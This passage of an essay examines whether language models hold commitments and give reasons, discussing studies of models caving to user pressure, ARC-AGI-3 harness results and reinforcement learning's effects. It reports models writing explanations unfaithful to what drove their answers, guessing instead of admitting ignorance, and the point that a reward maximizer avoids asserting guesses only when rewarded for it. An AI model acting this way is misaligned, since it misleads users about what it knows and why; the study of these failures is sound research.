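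Muhammad then proposed harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy", and asked Claude to reconsider. Claude accepted the terms but kept its conclusion, noting that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate lonely people, those people may not be choosing freely. Claude should therefore have revised its first commitment or explained why the comparison with social media still held.

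Finally, Muhammad told Claude to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions increased social withdrawal and worsened mental health. Claude acknowledged that this conflicted with what it had said about comfort, and agreed that a ban would be more defensible if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude was better at describing how a rational speaker would revise its commitments than at revising its own.

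The last part of this verdict seems too harsh. Muhammad cited no actual studies, and a model that abandoned its view as soon as a user mentioned studies would do badly on tests of whether models cave to users. Claude was arguably entitled to say only what would follow if the findings were real. Long-term harm also doesn't show that the comfort was never genuine.

One conversation shows very little, since the same model might have answered differently on another day. Muhammad acknowledges that the test is narrow. It is mainly useful as a method that others could repeat across hundreds of topics. They could list a model's commitments, introduce a claim that conflicts with one of them, and check which commitments the model still relies on.

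### People misreport their reasons too

People would fail many of these tests. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. The shoppers explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A model does much the same when it follows a hint and then argues for the answer on other grounds.

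Unfaithful explanations therefore can't exclude language models from the space of reasons unless they exclude us as well. Moreover, someone is entitled to a claim if their reason supports it, however the claim first occurred to them. A mathematician who saw a theorem in a dream is entitled to it once she has a proof. Unfaithful reasons are still a problem, because refuting them may not change the conclusion. If a model chose C because of a professor but justified it with chemistry, someone could refute the chemistry and find that the model still prefers C.

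Muhammad replies to the human comparison that people's lapses can be repaired, because others can remind a person of what she said, show her that it conflicts with what she says now, and hold her to the correction in future. By contrast, Muhammad thinks the continuity in Claude's answers comes mostly from the reader. A harness that recorded the model's claims would weaken this reply. Even so, the comparison with people doesn't excuse a high rate of error, since an adult who dropped a quarter of her correct judgments whenever someone contradicted her would be an unreliable witness.

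### Guessing and overstating

In Sellars's sense, a passenger who correctly guesses when the last train leaves doesn't know it, and isn't entitled to say it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something similar with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm calculates how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

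This rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, which is what matters for entitlement. It differs from the share of all answers that are false. A model that knew 80 answers out of 100 and guessed on 59% of the rest would give about 12 false answers. Another that knew only 20 and guessed on 11% of the rest would give about 9, although its rate is less than a fifth as high. Astra and Carbon both scored above 99% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at unfamiliar games evidently doesn't keep a model from guessing.

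A simple reward can teach a model to guess. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer instead scores −1, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so admitting ignorance is better. A reward maximizer will therefore follow the norm against asserting guesses only when the reward favors doing so.

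Speakers can also overstate a claim that has some support. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 225 argumentative texts: 75 by human experts, 75 by human non-experts, and 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human texts all predate ChatGPT's release. Bakhshi separates genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "may" and "some studies suggest", which tie a claim to evidence or limit its strength, from performed hesitancy, which sounds cautious without making clear what is uncertain. Performed hesitancy appeared about once every 9 sentences in the models' texts and once every 17 or 18 in the texts of both human groups. The models used genuine markers more often than the non-experts did, but less often than the experts.

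The models also used nearly twice as many three-part phrases as the experts, and fewer than half as many rhetorical questions. Bakhshi combines these measurements into one score. The score is the density of rhetorical devices times the density of performed hesitancy, divided by one plus the density of genuine markers. The models averaged 0.017, the non-experts 0.012 and the experts 0.009. The four models did not differ significantly from one another.

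These scores warrant caution. A language model labelled the texts, and Bakhshi didn't systematically check its labels against human ones. The prompts included instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi suspects that this made the models look better than usual, but it could also have led them to use the hesitant phrases. Above all, the score measures how a text sounds. Nobody checked whether the claims were true or what evidence supported them, so a modest text with no evidence could score higher than an eloquent one with plenty of evidence.

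### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore observed that nobody can sensibly assert sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The two halves could both be true, since it often rains without our knowing. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents you as believing it, and the second half denies that you do. A speaker who understood what the words mean but not what asserting them involves would have no reason to object to the sentence.

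Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested such sentences on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families. They told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely said, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," and asked whether this made sense. Across 200 topics, the models overall judged these sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference.

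The models also distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it aloud. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, and Robin says the same words as before. The words now make sense because Robin is only reading the first half, not asserting it. The models' acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, it rose by only 6 and 15 points, so the classroom setting alone doesn't explain the larger increases.

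Zheng and colleagues asked the models what Robin would be likely to say in 12 different situations. In one, Robin has good evidence that something is true but believes it is false, like a visitor who has seen the safety reports for a glass walkway and still expects it to break. Nearly all the models expected Robin to say what she believed, so most of them treated assertion as a matter of sincerity. Brandom's account requires the speaker to be entitled to the claim, and such a visitor would not be. But the models were predicting what Robin would say, and frightened people do say such things.

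The last step reversed the question by telling the models that Robin had said the paradoxical sentence and asking which situation she was in. A listener who understands speakers should consider only the situations in which a speaker might say it. Most of the models didn't do this consistently. Without reasoning, they accepted 2% to 34% of the situations they had themselves ruled out, depending on the model family, and with reasoning they accepted 27% to 58%. On some of the earlier tests, Qwen and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and hadn't worked it out from what asserting requires of a speaker.

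That conclusion fits the results, but the last step had no human comparison group, and people may be inconsistent at it too. Larger models may also do better. A more basic limitation is that every question was about Robin, so the experiment tests only whether a model knows the norms of assertion. A model could know them perfectly and still guess whenever it lacked an answer.

### A test for commitment

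Fleig-Goldstein proposes testing whether a system is committed to a goal by how it behaves, rather than by what it says about itself. Researchers choose a goal, such as winning at chess or giving true answers, and then change the limits the system works under, perhaps by giving it more memory, less time or misleading information. A system committed to the goal will change its methods so that it still does as well as anything with those limits could. For example, the best rule for choosing chess moves when a program can look five moves ahead may be a poor one when it can look fifty ahead. If so, a program that keeps the old rule after gaining the extra foresight fails the test.

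Commitment on this account comes in degrees. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and nothing else is available, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third never does. One system is more committed than another if it fails only under some of the conditions in which the other fails. This doesn't always give a ranking. If one vegan gives in only to hunger and another only to social awkwardness, neither is more committed.

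Fleig-Goldstein applies the idea to language models by treating a misleading prompt as a change in their limits. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, GPT-3 would often agree, but GPT-4 kept answering 6, which showed a limited commitment to arithmetic. Some image generators, asked for a room with no elephant, drew an elephant, apologized and drew another. Repeating a mistake after correction is strong evidence against a commitment, though the first mistake alone doesn't rule one out. By this standard, the experiments on caving have begun to show how far models' commitment to true answers extends.

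We also treat a system as responsible only if its failures are of a kind we can tolerate. We excuse a driver who misses a speed sign while avoiding a car that is overtaking dangerously, fine one who was distracted by thoughts of work, and take the licence from one who is repeatedly drunk. Language models fail in ways that fit none of these categories. We would not accept a pocket calculator that was wrong 1% of the time, and Fleig-Goldstein thinks we have yet to decide what to make of a model that invents 1% of its answers.

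The proposal makes commitment measurable, but it sets a low bar. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a smart toaster that ordered its own bread would be committed to toasting, and that even a stream rerouting itself around a rock might qualify in a very weak sense. AlphaZero might have some commitment to winning at chess, although it has none to any claim. The test also requires an estimate of the best possible performance under given limits, which nobody can calculate for an open-ended conversation. And because it measures success at a goal the experimenter sets, under changing conditions, a system could pass without anyone asking it for a reason. This makes the test closer to the reward criterion than to Brandom's game.

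### Finding AlphaZero's reasons for it

AlphaZero can't explain its moves, but researchers have looked inside its network for concepts that might explain them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) took copies of the network from different stages of training and showed them positions from human games. They then tested whether a simple formula could recover familiar chess concepts, such as the balance of material or the safety of the king, from the network's internal numbers. This worked for many concepts, and worked increasingly well as training went on, although AlphaZero had never trained on human games. The result shows that the network contains this information. It is harder to tell whether AlphaZero chooses its moves because of it, and the question is much like the one about hints and chains of thought.

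Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that human players did not already have. They searched the network's internal numbers for patterns that separated the lines of play AlphaZero's search preferred from inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it was not already typical of human games. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles. All four improved, though four players are too few to show how large the effect is.

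The grandmasters learned only from positions and moves, so they had to work out for themselves why the moves were good. Their reasons have to fit what the network does. A language model generates its own reasons, which may fit the question better than they fit the process that produced the answer. A grandmaster who has adopted one of AlphaZero's ideas can defend it or give it up if another player later finds a flaw in it.

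## Whether rewards or reasons produce the generality

Language models learn from human explanations in pretraining and from rewards afterwards, so supporters of either criterion can credit it for the models' breadth. AlphaZero learned only from reward and stayed narrow, but each of its networks was trained on only one game, which could also explain the narrowness. Researchers have to change one of these factors at a time to find out where the breadth comes from.

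### Three explanations

In LS20, a public ARC-AGI-3 game, stepping on certain tiles changes a symbol that serves as the player's key. The goal opens only when the key matches the picture at the goal. Suppose a language model that has never seen the game completes it and can also explain what the tiles do.

According to the reward explanation, a model reasons because its developers rewarded it for solving problems, and working out how something behaves usually earned more reward than guessing. "Reward is enough" explains a squirrel's memory for nuts in the same way. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning should give models abilities they lacked, and some of these should spread to tasks that nobody rewarded. Models should also stop reasoning carefully wherever a shortcut earns as much reward.

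According to the reasons explanation, the model copes with new tasks because it can state what it has learned as claims that it or anyone else can check, correct and reuse. For example, "The white plus turns the key" is as useful on level five as on level one, whereas a habit of going up and then left is useless once the walls move. Removing a model's earlier reasoning should therefore hurt its performance, especially on unfamiliar tasks. Invalid reasoning should help much less than valid reasoning, and good objections from others should help more than the same amount of extra thinking by the model on its own.

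According to the text explanation, breadth and fluent reasons have the same cause, and neither has to produce the other. A model that learns to predict trillions of words has to pick up a lot about keys, tiles and puzzles, and also about how people explain themselves. If this explanation is right, the base model should already have most of the abilities, later training should only bring them out, and systems that never trained on text should be narrow.

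### The same model with a better memory

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 without changing the model's weights, which held both its pretraining and its reward training fixed. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted its oldest part.

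OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized a long history instead of losing the beginning. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

The model's earlier thinking clearly helped it later. But OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official harness, which discarded it, put Sol in conditions it hadn't been trained in. A defender of the reward explanation would expect any policy to do worse after losing an input it had learned to rely on, as the *Pong* agents did when the opponent's paddle stopped moving.

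Zeng and colleagues used the same model and the same public games with a harness called Schema. It has the model decide which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter, then write the game's rules as a program. The model tests the program against what has happened so far, revises it when it fails, and uses it to plan. Sol scored 95.35%. (Their headline figure of about 99% combines two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, so it isn't a comparison with the model held fixed.)

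The scoring method raised this figure somewhat. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. If a model were equally likely to score 40 or 80 on a game, this rule would raise its average from 60 to 70 even if it played no better. The rule couldn't account for most of an 82-point rise.

The choice of games is a more serious concern. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that developers can tune a system to the public games, so ARC Prize doesn't consider scores on them a valid measure of progress. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports an extreme case in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The reasons behind the high score were probably the ones people had built into the harness.

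Schema also changes several things at once. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) raises this problem about an earlier agent that wrote rules as programs, simplified them on a schedule and checked them exactly against past moves. That agent's score alone couldn't show which of these had helped.

Written rules may not be necessary. *VISTA* (2026) describes a harness that relies on visual memory instead, which raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 40.68% to 100%. NVIDIA (2026) also reached 100% with Opus 5, using 12% fewer actions than VISTA. VISTA's 40.68% is the better baseline for both results, because the 30% that NVIDIA uses appears to be the official score of 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which comes from hidden games. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the competition's paper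 prize, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. The model has to work out for itself what the recorded events are evidence for.

The last row of the table comes from the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses for official scores. These games are a stronger test because developers can't tune a harness to them.

| What the harness added | Model | Games | Score before | Score after |
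|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained reasoning and summaries | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Rules written and tested as programs | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 95.4% |
| Visual memory | Claude Opus 5 | Public | 40.7% | 100% |
| Preserved reasoning, where the model had only its own notes before | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Hidden | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With only its notes, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 98% and 100% at both settings. Gemini 4 Argon showed a similar gap, scoring 49.8% with only its notes and 97.5% with its reasoning preserved.

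Being able to build on earlier conclusions made a very large difference to models whose training was the same in both conditions, which supports the reasons explanation. But the preserved reasoning that brought the score close to 100% is opaque to outsiders, unlike Astra's notes, which anyone could read and challenge, and this counts against the explanation. The preserved reasoning presumably helped because it kept more information, not because it was secret, but reasoning evidently doesn't have to be public to carry over from one level to the next.

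### Learning a game through notes

Frieder's competition system learned each test game only through its notes and the text in its model's context, and it had no trained component to decide what to explore. A list of rejected rules is useful because a model might otherwise retest one of them once its earlier thinking no longer fits in its context.

A model can record what it has found out about a game in a note, but it needs other abilities to write a good note and use it. The underlying model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, got those abilities from its earlier training. Reward also played a part, since one of the submissions Frieder selected switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning after six of its nine hours. Frieder attributes the result to many choices working together, as the phrase "No Silver Bullets" in the paper's title suggests.

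Another team's entry supports that conclusion. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) used the same language model on the same type of graphics card, also for nine hours. Their model could search a full record of each game and reuse functions it had written. Their best run scored 34.38%, less than half of Frieder's 75.56%. The two teams compressed and trained the model differently, so we can't attribute the gap to Frieder's notes, but having a record to consult was not enough.

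### False rules carry over too

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that cleared the first level of a game called wa30 on the false theory that it could push certain boxes. It failed the second level because it relied on the same theory. *No Reset* (2026) found the same weakness outside games, in agents that did a series of tasks, including software repairs, without having their memory cleared in between. The agents finished sooner by reusing scripts and knowledge, but they also carried over assumptions they had never checked.

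These failures fit the reasons explanation quite well. The agent applied a conclusion it had put into words to a new task, which hurt its performance because the conclusion was wrong. The reward couldn't expose the error on the first level, because the agent earned the same reward for clearing that level whatever it believed about boxes.

Aioanei and colleagues traced a similar case move by move in LS20. Their model stepped on the white plus, saw a flash and concluded that it had collected the plus. In fact, the plus had turned the key, which now matched the picture. Under either explanation, the goal would open, so reaching it couldn't show which was right. The model went straight to the goal and corrected its mistake only later. A human player at the same point stepped on the plus again, which undid the match but gave another chance to see what the plus did. In 9 of 18 recorded games, people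 turned the key again before entering the goal.

Aioanei and colleagues acknowledge that people may have done this out of curiosity, by accident or for some other reason. It also took extra moves, so under ARC-AGI-3's scoring rules the model's direct route was better on that level, even though the person had learned more about the game.

After Aioanei and colleagues fine-tuned their model, it checked its rules much more often but completed fewer levels, under the same time limits, of games it had not been trained on. Checking takes time, and a check is worthwhile only if its result could change what the player does next.

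### Whether reward adds abilities

If a base model solves a problem once in fifty attempts and solves it every time after reinforcement learning, the training may have created an ability or only made an existing one reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving both versions many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right.

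Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. It will solve almost none on the first try, but after 256 tries it has a more than 99% chance of having solved any given one. A trained version that always solves seven of the problems and never solves the other three scores much higher on the first try but lower after 256.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training helps models find answers more efficiently but doesn't enable them to solve new problems, and may even narrow the range they can solve. By contrast, training on a stronger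 model's written solutions did expand what a model could do. These results favour the text explanation and agree with Clay and colleagues' findings on the importance of the base model.

One reply is that a model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. On AIME problems, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model no matter how many attempts each had. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and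 found valid reasoning in most cases, so luck can't explain their whole result, but it may explain why the base models overtook the trained ones.

Longer and more varied training also produced a different result in *ProRL* (2025), where Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, and training did not expand what the model could solve on some mathematics problems where the base model was already good.

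The best evidence that reward can teach a model something new comes from an artificial task, because researchers know exactly what the model had learned before it was rewarded. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters. One might reverse a word, and another repeat its last letter. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that combined two operations. It learned to handle combinations it hadn't seen, including longer ones, and became better at combining steps in a different task whose basic steps it already knew. Training it to predict the text of correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

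This fits the reward explanation better than the text explanation, though text still plays an important part, because the model needed to know the separate operations before reward could teach it to combine them. *No Reset* found similar transfer on more realistic tasks. Reinforcement learning in sessions that kept their memory made agents better at using what they remembered, and the improvement carried over to other subjects and harnesses. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on the largest commercial models, where pretraining, worked examples and reward all change from one version to the next.

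### Systems that never learned from text

Some systems never trained on ordinary text can solve static puzzles from ARC Prize's two earlier tests. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) trained a small network only on such puzzles, and it solved 50.0% of the first test and 8.3% of the harder second one. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for the shortest rule that fits the examples, an approach similar to Solomonoff induction, and it solved 13.33% of the second test's public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. By December 2026, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% in the competition.

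So predicting text isn't necessary for working out an unfamiliar rule. But Claude Opus 5, which scored 90.4% on the second test, can also write a letter or repair a program. The small network can do neither, and Case and Danger had to write a separate version of their program to discover equations from measurements. These systems are narrow, as the text explanation predicts, but they are also far smaller than Opus 5. No one has trained a system of Opus 5's size on a comparable range of tasks without text, so we don't know how much of the narrowness comes from the lack of text.

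### Reasoning text with invalid steps

If models succeed because their reasons are good, bad reasons should lead to wrong answers. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with small language models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before giving a path, each model wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search procedure, so a program could check every step. Even models trained only on correct steps often wrote invalid ones and then gave a correct path.

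Stechly and colleagues also trained a model on steps that belonged to other mazes and so had nothing to do with the problem it was solving. It performed about as well as the model trained on correct steps, and better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze. Both beat a model that answered without writing any steps. The extra text seems to have helped in a way that doesn't depend on its meaning, perhaps by giving the network more computation before it had to answer.

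Wang, Min and colleagues had found a related result in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022). Ordinary language models that were shown worked examples with invalid steps kept more than 80% of the performance they had with valid ones. However, these models still wrote coherent reasoning. They had already learned how to reason and may have needed the examples only to show what sort of answer to give. The maze models had no such background, so they are the stronger evidence that meaningless steps can help.

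The maze models are also a very special case, because each had a single kind of task and its training rewarded any regular connection between the maze, the text and the path. In a harness like Schema, by contrast, the model writes a rule and a computer runs it to predict what will happen, so the plan will fail if the rule has the key turning the wrong way. The false theory about boxes likewise did harm because the agent acted on it. Valid reasoning matters when a later step depends on what the text means, but it can matter very little when the text only precedes an answer. This may also be why models in the experiments with hints could write irrelevant chemistry and still give the answer the hint suggested.

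### Testing a rule and answering to someone

The comparisons on ARC-AGI-3 support the idea that a model does better on new tasks when it can form a hypothesis, test it and build on the result. A person could do all of that alone, without the challenges from other people that Negarestani and Brandom require.

Playing a game can show that a rule is wrong, but players don't have to justify the rules they get right. A model that correctly guesses that the white plus turns the key scores at least as well as one that tested the rule three times. The ARC results therefore provide almost no evidence on whether having to justify their claims to others would make models more general.

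The closest thing to an outside objection comes from Aioanei and colleagues. They took points where their model had made a damaging mistake and sampled new replies under different conditions. In one case, the model had copied a single square of the board wrongly. Without help, its next step matched that of a successful game in 2 of 32 replies. It matched in none of 16 replies when the model was given general advice to check its work, and in 8 of 16 when it was given a note stating the fact it had missed.

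The benefit did not last when a broader package that included such notes ran throughout whole games. The average score was 19.19 with the package and 18.84 without it, a difference well within chance after 975 games in each condition. NVIDIA's system has a supervisor that watches for lack of progress and can step in, which also resembles help from a colleague. But in both cases the model did not have to justify anything and had no chance to defend itself when it was right.

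Other researchers have had several models discuss a question before answering. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that most of the improvement came from taking the majority answer, which needs no discussion. This counts against the idea that such groups do better because they exchange reasons. In these debates, though, a model often sees that others disagree without seeing a good argument, and models tend to give in to pressure. A better experiment would give two copies of a model the same amount of text to work with. One would use it all for private thinking, while the other would have to answer a competent critic. Both would then attempt new tasks alone. If the second did better, being challenged would have taught it something that carried over to new tasks.

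For now, the text explanation best accounts for where the models got most of their knowledge and basic skills. Reward training made those skills more reliable and, in some cases, combined them into new ones. Testing and remembering conclusions then let a model use those skills in games it had never seen. The reasons explanation has good support where it concerns private reasoning, but very little where it concerns other people.

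### How goals and claims come apart

This explains why the two criteria can agree so often even though they measure different things. Good reasoning helps a system reach its goals and produces claims it can defend. But an agent can reach a goal without having a claim to defend, as AlphaZero did when it beat Stockfish. It can also have a claim that wouldn't survive a challenge. The agent with the theory about boxes earned its credit for the first level, but its only explanation of how it did so was false.

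A player can also give reasons without scoring well. Suppose a member of the public gets stuck on the third level of an ARC-AGI-3 game. If someone asks why she keeps walking into a box, she can say that she thought it would move, accept that it doesn't and give up the theory. She may still never finish the game. Astra would easily outscore her, but she is answerable for her claims on every version of the normative criterion, including those on which no language model is answerable. GPT-5.5 is a partial counterpart among machines. In its analysis of older models, ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 could state the right idea about a game without turning it into a plan.

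An agent can most easily earn reward without giving sound reasons when nothing in the environment depends on whether its claims are true. In the first level of wa30, a false theory happened to produce a sequence of moves that cleared the level. If the agent had also lost points for each wrong prediction about the boxes, its theory would have reduced its reward, and it would have had a reason to test it. Even then, it could have collected all its points without explaining itself to anyone.
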